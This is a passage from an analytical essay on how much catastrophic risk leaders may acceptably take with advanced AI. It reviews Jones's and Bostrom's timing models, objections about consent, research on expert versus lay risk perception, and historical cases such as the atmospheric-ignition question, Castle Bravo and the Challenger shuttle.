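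The best level of spending on reducing AI risk depends heavily on how dangerous AI is and how well the spending works. Jones ran ten million simulations with different assumptions, and the best level averaged 8.1% of GDP. In a third of them it was zero, because the risk was tiny or money could do little about it. For comparison, Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP to limit COVID-19, which carried a mortality risk of about 0.3%. In an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, Jones said the right amount for AI was "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

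Competition can also make a gamble that would have been worth taking no longer worthwhile. *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie, 2026), a draft bachelor's thesis, adds a race between two teams to Jones's model. With logarithmic utility and the 1% yearly risk, a single planner would use AI for the equivalent of 40 years, and humanity would have a 67% chance of surviving. In one example of a close race, the losing team ends up with 30% less than the winner, and the leading team uses AI for the equivalent of 139 years to stay ahead. The chance of survival falls to about 25%, and using AI is worth 4.9, less than the 6 from never starting. The argument for boldness therefore depends on who is taking the gamble and under what pressure, as well as on the technology.

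### Counting the deaths during delay

Jones's thresholds rise most when AI extends life, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom bases an argument on that possibility. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, many from diseases that a superintelligence might cure. Bostrom counts only the interests of people already alive.

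The simplest version of the argument compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left. If it cured ageing, everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and could expect to live about another 1,400 years. Launching would then raise life expectancy as long as (1 − p) × 1,400 is more than 40, where p is the probability that launching kills everyone. This holds for p up to about 97%. If superintelligence only improved medicine enough to add 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

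Those figures leave out the option of waiting while researchers make the technology safer. Suppose they can remove a tenth of the remaining risk each year. When the risk is 50%, a year's delay lowers it by about 5 percentage points. The delay also gives the average person a 2.5% chance of dying before the launch, but that costs them a long life only if the launch would have succeeded, so the loss is about 1.25 points. Waiting is clearly better. When the risk is down to 10%, another year gains 1 point and loses about 2.25, so it is time to launch. In general, people should wait until the risk has fallen to

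(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r),

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), m₁ is the rate after a successful one (1/1,400) and r is the rate at which research reduces the risk (about 0.105 here). This comes to 19%, far below 97%. Starting from a 50% risk, the wait would be about nine years. If researchers could halve the risk every year, people should hold out for 3.4%. If they could remove only 1% of it each year, people should launch at any risk below 69%, because waiting would achieve so little.

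Bostrom also models people as valuing each extra year of life less than the one before, which makes them more cautious. He points out that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying at once. But he sets this kind of risk aversion at 0.26, which is low. A person with that value would refuse the coin flip but accept a gamble with a 60% chance of doubling their remaining years and a 40% chance of immediate death.

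In other versions of the model, the speed of safety research can change. Bostrom expects it to be fastest just after developers have built a system that is ready to launch, because they can then test that system directly. Under many assumptions, the best plan is to reach that point quickly and then pause for a few months or years before deploying the system widely. He warns that a clumsy pause could backfire. If it came too early, people might be less willing to pause again when it mattered, and an exemption for national security could push the work into military programmes. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) adds that the systems a laboratory has already built stay dangerous during a pause. A month's delay is therefore worthwhile only if what the laboratory learns prevents more harm later than those systems are expected to do in the meantime.

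### Replies to Bostrom

Many critics objected that Bostrom leaves out future generations. Someone who cared only about whether humanity survives would replace the yearly death rate in the calculation with the yearly chance of extinction from other causes. If that chance is 0.1% and research still removes a tenth of the AI risk each year, they should launch when the AI risk has fallen to about 1%, rather than 19%. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) found that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who valued their own survival should accept more risk.

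Bostrom told critics of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the online forum LessWrong that counting only existing people is worth studying as one part of a fuller ethics, though he does not claim it is the correct view. He added that governments already spend far more on their current citizens than on people in the distant future. One critic replied that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to human extinction, which seems right. A voter who would pay little for the comfort of people in the year 3000 may still care a lot that people exist then.

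Other participants said that Bostrom had neglected outcomes worse than death, such as a small group using AI to dominate everyone else permanently. His main models omit such outcomes, and including them would lower the acceptable risk. Several also pointed out that medicine might extend lives without superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that this would justify a longer wait. If new treatments gave the average person 100 more years instead of 40, the risk would have to fall to 8% before launch, rather than 19%.

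### Whose threshold should count

Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom's paper never mentions consent, which a surgeon needs from a patient however good the odds. He accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, and proposes that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. He also guesses that most people would reject even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in return for the prospect of living to 1,000, though he has no survey to support this.

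In Bostrom's own model, the acceptable risk depends on how long a person expects to live, so one person's threshold can't be applied to everyone. With the same rate of safety progress as before, someone who expects to live ten more years should want to launch when the risk falls to 48%, while someone who expects to live sixty more should wait until it reaches 13%. A launch at a 30% risk might therefore be sensible for an elderly leader but terrible for his grandchildren. Bostrom accepts that the old and the sick have reason to prefer an earlier launch than the young and healthy.

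Averages can hide this conflict. A treatment that was certain to kill nine people in ten and gave the survivors 1,400 years would raise average life expectancy from 40 years to 140, but nobody would call it good medicine. Yet Jones and Bostrom both treat a 90% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 90% of people. Jones notes that many people think extinction is worse, which would lower the acceptable risk.

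Defenders of bold leaders have several answers to the objection from consent, one of which is that elected leaders have a mandate to take risks for their voters. This argument has some force when the voters themselves bear the risk, as when a parliament approves a domestic power station, but much less when the risk is global. An American president is elected by a country with about 4% of the world's population, and company chief executives have no mandate from the public. Elections also settle many questions at once, and hardly anyone chooses a candidate based on how high a chance of catastrophe the government may accept.

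Voters may also want leaders who are bolder than they are, to make hard choices they would avoid themselves. In the German surveys, legislators report more willingness to take risks than their voters do, but this may only reflect who runs for office. Voters also tend to take confidence as a sign of competence, so they may choose a bold candidate because she seems able, without agreeing to face more danger. A survey could test whether voters want bolder leaders by asking people for the highest chance of catastrophe they would accept and the highest they would want their leader to accept. If the second figure were usually higher, the argument would be much stronger.

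A more serious reply is that inaction also harms people without their consent. Patients who die while waiting for a cure never agreed to the delay, and anyone who wants to stop a project until the public approves it must justify those deaths. But this doesn't show that the leader's threshold should replace the public's. Suppose that the chance of catastrophe is 10%, the public would accept at most 5% and the leader would accept 20%. If the public has already considered the lives that the technology would save, its threshold would be lower than 5% without them, and using them to justify a higher threshold would count them twice. If the leader believes that people underrate the benefits, she should try to persuade them.

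### Limits for reactors and aircraft

Regulators of other technologies set risk limits far below the thresholds Jones and Bostrom calculate. A nuclear plant running at the highest risk the British regulator tolerates, 1 in 10,000 a year, would take about 830 years to accumulate the 8% risk that a person with γ = 3 would accept for ten times the income. The aviation limit of one in a billion per flight-hour is stricter still.

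These limits and Jones's thresholds may nevertheless reflect similar values. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1-in-10,000 chance of death is worth $1,000, and avoiding a one-in-a-million chance is worth $10. People living near a nuclear plant could usually get their electricity from somewhere else, so the plant benefits them only modestly and demanding a very low risk makes sense. A technology that made everyone ten times richer or cured ageing would justify a higher limit on risk.

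Nobody knows in advance how large the gain will be. A fixed limit on risk doesn't depend on what developers promise, but if the limit rose with the expected benefit, developers could get permission to take more risk by forecasting larger gains. Overconfident developers would make such forecasts sincerely. If income only doubled, the thresholds in the worked example would fall from 28%, 13% and 8% to 10%, 8% and 6%. A leader who accepted a 20% risk because she expected a tenfold gain would have taken at least twice the risk that the real gain could justify.

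## Do ordinary people or experts see hazards more accurately?

A leader who overrides public fear of a new technology may be correcting a mistake. If most people put the chance of catastrophe at 20% and the true figure is 2%, their p in the builder's formula is too high. But people may instead judge the odds about as well as she does and give L a larger value because they count more kinds of harm.

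### What accident records reveal

In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to infer how much risk people accept by comparing the death rates of various activities, taken from American accident records, with estimates of their benefits in money. He concluded that people accept risks about 1,000 times greater when the risks are voluntary, as in skiing, than when they are involuntary. He also suggested that acceptable risk rises with the cube of the benefit, so that people would accept eight times the risk for twice the benefit. When a catastrophe is much worse than success is good, the highest acceptable probability of catastrophe is close to B/L, the benefit of success divided by the loss from catastrophe. A thousandfold gap would therefore mean that people count an imposed harm as about a thousand times worse than the same harm freely risked.

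The evidence for that figure is thin. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, reanalysed Starr's data and found that the line for involuntary risks rested on four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Natural hazards have no benefit, so Starr had placed that point arbitrarily. The other three points fitted a sixth-power curve best, while the voluntary activities fitted a power of 1.8. These two curves cross, so the gap between them depends on the size of the benefit and disappears at one point. Otway and Cohen also had little confidence in their own curves, because moving a single point would change them greatly.

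Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 per person a year by estimating how much income the country would lose without it. Otway and Cohen showed that a method based on the industry's output gave at most $100. If acceptable risk rises with the cube of the benefit, this tenfold reduction in the estimated benefit is enough to eliminate the thousandfold gap for electricity.

Accident records also can't show how dangerous people thought an activity was. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) points out that most drivers consider themselves better than average, and that each safe trip seems to confirm it. At the time, only about one American car trip in 3.5 million ended in a fatal accident, but over a lifetime of 40,000 trips the chance of being killed was about 1%. Some of what Starr took for tolerance of voluntary risk may have been a failure to notice the risk.

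### Asking people directly

Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues tried another method in *How safe is safe enough?* (1978). They gave 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, and their spouses a list of 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles to nuclear power. Some participants rated each item's risk of death, giving 10 to the safest and scoring the others in proportion, while others rated its benefits. Everyone then judged how much safer each item should be, or how much riskier it could acceptably be. Participants wanted the item to be safer in half of these judgements. They would accept somewhat higher risks from more beneficial items, which supports Starr's general idea but not his formula.

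The researchers later gave the list to students, members of a service club called the Active Club, and risk experts. *Rating the Risks* (1979) compares the groups' answers with the best available estimates of yearly deaths, which existed for 25 of the 30 items.

| Group | Rank of nuclear power (1 = riskiest of 30) | Correlation between risk ratings and yearly deaths |
|---|---|---|
| League of Women Voters | 1 | 0.62 |
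| Students | 1 | 0.50 |
| Active Club | 8 | 0.56 |
| Experts | 20 | 0.92 |

The experts' ratings followed the death tolls so closely that the experts seem to have taken "risk" to mean expected deaths per year. They rated X-rays, surgery and swimming as riskier than the other groups did, and police work and mountain climbing as much less risky.

League members ranked nuclear power as riskier than motor vehicles, which killed about 50,000 Americans a year. Even a nuclear disaster that killed 100,000 people would have to happen every other year to match that toll. The lay groups must therefore have meant something other than annual deaths by "risk", or held very different beliefs about nuclear power than the experts did.

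Participants also rated each hazard on nine scales, such as how voluntary, new, controllable and potentially catastrophic it was. Many of the ratings were correlated. For instance, people usually saw voluntary risks as well known and controllable too. Using factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few dimensions underlying many related ratings, the researchers found two. A hazard scores high on dread if it seems uncontrollable, catastrophic and fatal and provokes a gut fear. It scores high on the unknown if it is new, its effects are delayed, and neither scientists nor the people exposed understand it well. Nuclear power was at or near the bad end of every scale, while X-rays, which also involve radiation, were not. Ratings of dread and deadliness, together with people's own guesses about deaths in normal and disastrous years, predicted the League members' and students' risk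 ratings almost perfectly, but none of the nine scales predicted the experts' ratings.

The broad pattern has lasted. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the 1978 study with 75 Americans recruited online in 2013, 33 of whom rated risks. Their ranking of the hazards had a correlation of 0.83 with the original ranking, and the same two dimensions appeared. Nuclear power ranked second in perceived risk, after handguns, though it no longer seemed especially unknown.

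Other results did not hold up. Participants were no more willing to accept the risks of beneficial activities than those of less useful ones. Hazards that scored high for being unknown, such as food colouring, tended to seem less risky, so unfamiliarity alone does not seem to frighten people. Some answers are hard to explain. On average, participants who had rated risks wanted skiing to be 12 times safer but were nearly satisfied with the current risk from handguns. With a sample this small, the rankings are more believable than the figures for acceptable risk.

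### Neglected odds or neglected harms

*Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978) found that people overestimate rare causes of death and underestimate common ones. According to Slovic and colleagues, participants thought that homicide killed about as many Americans as strokes did, when strokes killed 11 times as many. People tend to judge an event as likely if they can easily remember or imagine an example, and newspapers report many homicides. Two American newspapers ran about three times as many articles on homicides as on deaths from disease, although disease killed almost 100 times as many people. Estimates of deaths closely tracked newspaper coverage, though editors may also print what readers already worry about.

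If fear of new technologies comes from errors in judging risk, following public opinion will lead to avoidable deaths. *Risk Within Reason* argues that society pays too much attention to unlikely but memorable dangers and to frontier technologies whose risks are hard to estimate, and too little to cars and diet. If a million dollars would prevent either one death at a nuclear plant or ten on the roads, spending it on the plant would result in nine more deaths than spending it on the roads.

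That conclusion depends on counting every death equally, which many people would dispute. Someone might reasonably give more weight to deaths among people who never agreed to the risk or gain nothing from it. Even a simple count involves a choice of values. As Science News' *Risky Business* explains, measuring risk in deaths per million treats quick and lingering deaths alike, while measuring it in years of life lost gives more weight to the young. Slovic told the magazine that "Defining risk is thus an exercise in power."

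A hazard that kills 100 people every year has the same average toll as one with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing 100,000. A country can absorb the steady losses, but the disaster might destroy a city that never recovers. The 1 in 1,000 estimate is also much harder to check than a steady toll, so people who give less weight to uncertain figures have a second reason to fear the disaster more.

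These values can't explain all of the fear of nuclear power, though, because the public and the experts also disagreed about the facts. When *Rating the Risks* asked people to imagine a disastrous year, almost 40% expected nuclear power to kill more than 10,000 people, and over a quarter expected at least 100,000 deaths. An official American study had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, not counting later deaths from cancer, and had about a 1 in 2 million chance of happening in any year.

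The public's estimates are only a rough guide to what people believed, because the answers depended on how the question was asked. When researchers asked people directly for the death rate from influenza, the average answer was 393 per 100,000 cases. When the researchers instead told people that 80 million people caught it each year and asked how many died, the answers implied a rate of 6 per 100,000. A leader who wants to know whether the public has misjudged the odds would need to ask the question in several ways.

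The psychologist Lennart Sjöberg doubts that dread explains much about perceived risk. In *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication* (2006), he argues that researchers measured dread badly, and that repeating a flawed method doesn't make its results more reliable. The two dimensions predict average ratings across hazards much better than they predict one person's opinion. For example, people on average dread reactors more than bicycles, but this does little to explain why one neighbour opposes a reactor and another welcomes it. Dread may also be partly a result of perceived risk, since people who already think a technology is deadly have good reason to dread it.

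### How much better experts are

*An empirical test of the relative validity of expert and lay judgments* (Wright, Bolger and Rowe, 2002) reports that the famous contrast between experts and the public came from a sample of only 15 experts from different fields, and that no other study had tested which group judged the size of risks more accurately. *Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk* (Rowe and Wright) reviewed nine studies and found little evidence that experts judged risks differently from the public or more accurately. In the more recent studies, differences in social background between the groups could have explained the results.

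Wright and colleagues ran a fairer test by comparing insurance underwriters, who assess risks for a living, with university students. The underwriters judged life-threatening events only slightly better on several measures. Both groups ranked the dangers well, overestimated the chance of dying from them, and underestimated how much deadlier some were than others.

Experts can also fail to notice what an analysis leaves out. Fischhoff and colleagues showed students a diagram of reasons why a car might not start and asked what share of failures each would cause. Students who saw the full diagram gave 7.8% to "all other problems". Other students saw the diagram with three branches removed. They should have given 46.8% to "all other problems", but they gave only about twice as much as the first group. Professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience were almost as bad at noticing the gaps.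 This matters most for a new technology, because nobody has a complete list of the ways it can fail.

Responsibility for a hazard seems to affect experts' judgement more than expertise does. Sjöberg reports that experts see risks much as the public does, except that they judge the risks they are responsible for managing to be drastically smaller. In a 1994 study by Sjöberg and Drottz-Sjöberg, summarised in CARISMAND's *The difference in perceptions of risk between experts and non-experts* (2018), specialists in nuclear waste and radiation rated nuclear hazards as low but rated radon, a natural radioactive gas, as high as the public did. Responsibility may have made them complacent about nuclear hazards. They may also have been right about both, since radon does cause lung cancer and they may have known more than the public about the safeguards at nuclear sites. Another possibility is that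 people who already thought the industry safe were more likely to join it.

### Who sees less danger

Perceived risk also differs between groups within the public. The first evidence came from survey data in the early 1990s and surprised Slovic and other researchers, according to Science News. Finucane and colleagues reported in 2000 that white men in the United States tended to see less risk in a range of hazards than white women and people of other races did. Work led by the legal scholar Dan Kahan linked this gap to worldview and found that white men who favoured social hierarchy and individualism worried least about hazards such as guns and pollution.

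Trust also affects how people perceive risk, but Sjöberg finds that trust in the people managing a hazard has much less influence than trust in the science. Someone may consider a regulator honest and still doubt that anyone understands the technology well enough to control it.

Men tend to see less danger than women do, and they are overrepresented in parliaments, so a group of leaders may see less danger than the public does even before studying the technology. Some of the apparent boldness of German legislators in the surveys could therefore reflect a lower estimate of the danger.

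Lower estimates aren't necessarily wrong, because people don't all face the same risk. If a chemical plant gives its neighbours a 1% chance of serious illness and everyone else a 0.1% chance, a director who lives across town may judge her own risk correctly but misjudge the neighbours'.

### Hazards with and without a record

Bolger and Wright proposed that experts judge well when the task resembles their daily work and they get good data and feedback. *Aviation Risk Perception* (Thomson, Önkal and colleagues, 2004) tested this by comparing 36 experienced Turkish military helicopter pilots with 28 trainees. After an accident, investigators send every unit a report on its causes, so the experienced pilots had plenty to learn from. The experienced pilots' ratings of 13 kinds of incident had an average correlation of 0.29 with how often the incidents happened, compared with −0.04 for the trainees.

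The experienced pilots' correlation was low partly because they also considered how likely an incident was to injure or kill someone. In that respect they were more like the lay groups in the American studies than like the experts.

Better judgement did not make the pilots more careful. Across both groups, those with more flying hours were more likely to choose the risky option in five imagined situations, such as flying in bad weather to catch a plane home. Thomson and colleagues suggest that skill had made them overconfident. The experienced pilots were also older. Pilots whose risks had ended in a fatal crash could not take part, so the survivors may have underestimated the danger of taking risks.

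Experts' estimates of how many people will die deserve more weight than the public's when a hazard has a long record, as car travel and common surgery do. But their expertise gives them no special authority to judge how much worse a death from an imposed risk is than one from a voluntary risk, or whether the people who bear a risk receive enough in return. The people affected can better judge these questions if they know the odds.

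Experts lose much of their advantage in estimating the odds when a technology is untried. Accident investigations help pilots because the chance of a hydraulic failure, for example, stays much the same for years. If a technology changes quickly, its early accident record may be out of date, and there is no record of a catastrophe that has never happened. Slovic and colleagues concluded that neither side of the nuclear debate clearly had the more accurate view. Vivid images of disaster may inflate the public's fears, but experts may overlook some of the ways a system could fail.

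The physicist John Holdren argued that nuclear plants are so complex that a safety analysis may well contain serious errors, which makes a tiny calculated risk meaningless. Suppose an analysis puts the yearly chance of disaster at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the true figure is one in a thousand. The overall chance is then about 1 in 91,000, which is 11 times the official figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error. Someone who can't check the engineering can still ask how often similar analyses have been wrong.

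## How well have builders judged the danger of their own technology?

There are few recorded cases of builders estimating the danger of their own project before anyone knew how it would turn out. Some of these estimates were sound, and others were wrong by a factor of a thousand. They are better evidence here than surveys showing that executives and officials are too sure of their answers, because predicting share prices is not much like judging the danger of a bomb or a rocket.

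### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In the summer of 1942, a small group of physicists met at Berkeley, California, to discuss how an atomic bomb might work. One of them, Edward Teller, asked whether the bomb's heat could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. The energy released might heat the surrounding air enough to cause more fusion, until the whole atmosphere burned. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the laboratory at Los Alamos that built the bomb, took a train to Michigan to warn his superior, Arthur Compton.

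Hans Bethe, an expert on the fusion reactions that power stars, looked at the problem while Oppenheimer was away. Bethe recalled in a 1991 interview with Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, that he had found the reaction "just incredibly unlikely", and said that Teller and Oppenheimer soon agreed. But Wiescher and Langanke (2024) explain in *Manhattan Project astrophysics* that physicists could not rule ignition out completely, because nobody had yet measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse.

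The calculation compares how fast hot air gains energy from fusion with how fast it loses energy when fast-moving electrons give off X-rays, which escape because air is transparent to them. If the loss is greater than the gain at every temperature, the reaction dies out. Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin made this argument in a classified report in August 1946, a year after the first atomic explosion, the Trinity test. Because measurements were missing, they assumed the worst. In their main calculation, nitrogen nuclei reacted whenever they collided, and all the energy released stayed in the air as heat. The loss was still greater than the gain at every temperature. The margin was narrowest at a little over 100 billion degrees, where the loss was about 1.6 times the gain. The air around a bomb of that time reached only about a million degrees, according to Bethe (1946), who explained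 the case to the public in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.

Bethe also pointed out that stars contain the same elements as air and water, at temperatures of up to about 20 million degrees, yet burn over billions of years instead of exploding. He treated this only as supporting evidence, because astronomers' figures for the temperatures inside stars also came from theory.

The builders were right that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. In the 1950s, physicists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory found by measurement that nitrogen nuclei fuse less readily than the 1946 report had assumed. *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe* (Batzel, 1975) describes a later simulation at the Livermore weapons laboratory of a 375-megaton explosion, about 25 times the largest American test. In the simulation, fusion in the air stopped after adding less than 2.5% to the bomb's energy,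 and Batzel called ignition "completely impossible".

This is a good record for people working in secret, in wartime, against a rival they believed might get the bomb first. They took a frightening idea seriously and chose assumptions that exaggerated the danger. But everyone who checked the work belonged to the project, and the fullest version of the argument came a year after the Trinity test. In it, Konopinski, Marvin and Teller still called further work "highly desirable", because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

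### The limit of three in a million

The episode is best known for Compton's supposed decision to stop the project if the chance of destroying the earth was more than about three in a million. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* traces this to a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement. Buck wrote that Compton had told her about the limit, and that the calculated risk had come out slightly below it. Later writers have repeated the figure, not always accurately, and Horgan gives it as one in three million.

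There are several reasons to distrust Buck's figure of just under three in a million. She was writing 17 years after Oppenheimer's trip to Michigan and had no scientific training. Compton's memoir, *Atomic Quest* (1956), gives no number and describes a stricter standard, that nobody should ever build the bomb unless Oppenheimer's team could firmly conclude that it would not explode the air or the sea. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, many of the quotations in Buck's article repeat the memoir almost word for word, so it is unclear how much came from an interview. Bethe thought that she had completely misunderstood Compton. The calculation also produces a ratio of energy lost to energy gained, and it is hard to see how anyone could have turned that into a probability.

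However, Compton lived for three years after the article appeared and never disputed it, so AI Impacts concludes that he probably did set such a limit. His silence is weak evidence, since people often let newspaper errors pass. Bethe told Horgan that Compton never saw the detailed calculations and was still uneasy after the war, so Compton may have put a rough number on his own doubts when he spoke to Buck. There is no evidence that he used such a number to make a decision in 1942 or 1945.

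Compton's attitude is better documented. He wrote in his memoir that it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. Taken literally, this means he would have accepted no risk at all, a standard no project could meet. A threshold of three in a million would mean that he considered the end of mankind about 333,000 times as bad as getting the bomb was good. Either way, the threshold he claimed was far lower than the several percent or more that Jones and Bostrom calculate for advanced AI, even though he feared that Hitler would get the bomb first. But he was writing a decade after the war, when he knew that the bomb had not ignited the atmosphere.

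Hitler apparently heard of a similar danger. Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, wrote in his 1970 memoir that he had asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a nuclear chain reaction would stay under control, and got no definite answer. According to Speer, Hitler was "plainly not delighted" that the earth under his rule might become a glowing star, though he sometimes joked about scientists setting the globe on fire. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, cites this as one reason Germany did not pursue the bomb. Nautilus has a more ordinary explanation: German scientists doubted they could finish a bomb in time to affect the war. Speer's story is therefore poor evidence that fear of catastrophe stopped anyone.

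### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, in a test named Castle Bravo. The military wanted a bomb that an aircraft could carry, so the designers at Los Alamos had replaced the very cold liquid fuel of an earlier device with a solid lithium compound. They expected a yield of about 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, but the actual yield was 15 megatons.

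Brookings' *Castle Bravo* notes that about 40% of the lithium in the bomb's fuel was lithium-6, which the designers knew would help feed the explosion. Nearly all the rest was lithium-7, which they thought was almost inert. But in the bomb's intense burst of neutrons, lithium-7 also broke apart and produced tritium, a powerful fusion fuel. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated nearby islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

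The designers' best guess was wrong, but their range of 4 to 8 megatons was the more revealing mistake. It may have been reasonable for the errors they knew about, such as imperfect compression of the fuel, but it did not account for a reaction they had dismissed. This is overprecision, and the actual result can fall above or below a range that is too narrow. Koon, another bomb in the same series, exploded with much less force than predicted, according to the hobbyist site Sonicbomb.

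Some physicists at the same laboratory had done better on atmospheric ignition because they assumed the highest plausible reaction rate for nitrogen and checked whether the air would still be safe. The Bravo designers used their best guess for lithium-7. If they had crudely counted all the lithium as fuel, instead of 40% of it, their prediction would have risen from 6 megatons to 15, which was the actual yield. The match is partly luck, since yield doesn't rise in proportion to fuel, but a worst-case figure of that size would have justified a much larger evacuation area.

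### When the calculation itself may be wrong

Holdren's objection to reactor safety studies applies to any calculated risk, because the calculation may itself be wrong. The overall chance of a catastrophe is

P(model right) × p₁ + P(model wrong) × p₂,

where p₁ is the risk calculated within the model and p₂ is the risk if the model is wrong. Suppose that physicists calculate a risk of three in a million, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that they have made a serious mistake, in which case the risk is 1 in 10. The second part of the sum is then 100 in a million, and refining the calculation until p₁ is zero would leave 97% of the risk in place.

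A second argument that rests on different evidence helps much more. Suppose the argument from the stars has a 1 in 20 chance of being wrong, whether or not the first argument is. The chance that both are wrong is then 1 in 20,000, which cuts the second part of the sum from 100 in a million to 5 in a million. If the two arguments share an assumption, the gain is smaller.

Polborn uses Castle Bravo to argue that a realistic estimate of the risk of igniting the atmosphere might have been about 1%, because designers of early nuclear weapons quite often chose the wrong model. He is right that the ignition calculation could not by itself support a figure like three in a million. But he doesn't derive the 1% from anything, and the Castle Bravo error was in a best guess about lithium, which is more likely to fail than the worst-case assumption about nitrogen used in the ignition calculation.

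Bethe objected to treating ignition of the atmosphere as a question of probability. In 1976 he wrote that it "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." The air either can burn or can't, but the probability describes how sure physicists were entitled to be before they had measured the reaction. Bethe had once spoken in those terms himself. Soon after the war, Time reported him telling a Senate committee that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely".

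In 1999, after news reports suggested that a new particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory might destroy the earth, the laboratory's director asked a committee of physicists to investigate. They gave theoretical reasons why the collider was safe, then added an argument that relied less on theory. Cosmic rays have bombarded the moon throughout its history, and the moon is still there. From this evidence they calculated upper limits on the risk that ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 2 in 100 billion, depending on their assumptions.

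A second group, at the European laboratory CERN, put the upper limit on the risk at 2 in 100 million and called it "safe and stringent". The physicist Adrian Kent replied that this was equivalent to 120 expected deaths, and that no one would allow an experiment that was certain to kill 120 people. His comparison is a little unfair because an upper limit is not a best estimate, and both groups thought the true risk was far lower. Kent also proposed, more persuasively, that scientists agree on an acceptable risk well before the experiment, with help from experts who have no stake in it. Brookhaven's physicists published their assessment only a year before the collider started, and in the final version they declined to say what risk would be acceptable.

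### The Space Shuttle

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated, asked people at NASA how often they expected to lose a shuttle. In an appendix to the commission's report, he wrote that the answers ranged from about 1 flight in 100, from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from managers. If the managers were right, Feynman noted, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for about 300 years and expect to lose only one.

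About 1 in 25 earlier rockets had failed, and Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a reasonable figure for mature designs. The managers had not based their figure on this record. NASA officials argued that those rockets had carried no crew and that a vehicle with people on board was bound to be far more reliable, which assumed they had already achieved the safety they needed.

NASA flew the shuttle 135 times between 1981 and 2011 and lost two orbiters, *Challenger* and *Columbia*, or about 1 in every 68 flights. If the true risk had been 1 in 100,000 per flight, the chance of losing two or more would have been about one in a million. At 1 in 100 per flight, it would have been 39%.

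The engineers had an advantage in this comparison, because Feynman collected their estimates after one of the first 25 flights had ended in disaster. The remaining 110 flights are a fairer test. At the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100, NASA should have expected to lose 1.1 of them, and it lost one. But that is only a single accident, and NASA had partly redesigned the shuttle after *Challenger*, so the true risk could have been several times higher or lower than the engineers thought. The managers' figure still looks too low, because it implies only a 0.1% chance of losing any of the 110.

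Feynman suggested two explanations for the managers' figure. The managers may have exaggerated the shuttle's reliability to keep government money coming, or they may have believed what they said because they had lost touch with their engineers, which would be overconfidence.

### How organisations lose bad news

The space shuttle *Challenger* was lost because a rubber ring that sealed a joint in one of its booster rockets had stiffened in the cold and let hot gas escape. Gas had damaged such rings on earlier flights. The designers had never meant the rings to erode, but managers became more willing to accept the damage as normal each time a shuttle returned safely. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance".

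The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised NASA to wait for warmer weather. NASA had already postponed the flight several times, and its officials challenged the advice. The company's managers then overruled their engineers. The senior officials who approved the launch never learned of the objection, according to the commission, so better judgement on their part would not have helped much.

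Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, argue that people often think of disasters as freak events when someone in the organisation knew about the hazard and nobody acted. They blame constant rushing, weak internal controls and cultures of "no bad news". One of their examples is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that killed and injured patients in the 1980s. Operators and regulators discounted reports of accidents because they were too confident in the design. Another is Boeing's 737 MAX-8 airliner. Boeing told regulators that a new subsystem had worked well in a military tanker, but the airliner's version differed in important ways, and Boeing did not tell pilots about the differences. After fatal crashes, regulators grounded the aircraft for more than a year.

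Kroll and colleagues also describe how engineers can produce a reassuring risk estimate without hiding anything, by multiplying the small failure probabilities of individual parts, often taken from the manufacturers, and assuming that the parts fail independently. If two seals each fail once in 1,000 flights, the calculated chance that both fail on the same flight is one in a million. But the actual chance could be close to one in 1,000 if cold weather weakens both at once.

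Investigators of a disaster will nearly always find that someone gave a warning, though, because large projects generate many warnings. Most of them come to nothing. To show that ignoring warnings causes disasters, researchers would have to compare organisations that had accidents with similar ones that didn't, and check whether those without accidents listened more.

### A danger that scientists overestimated

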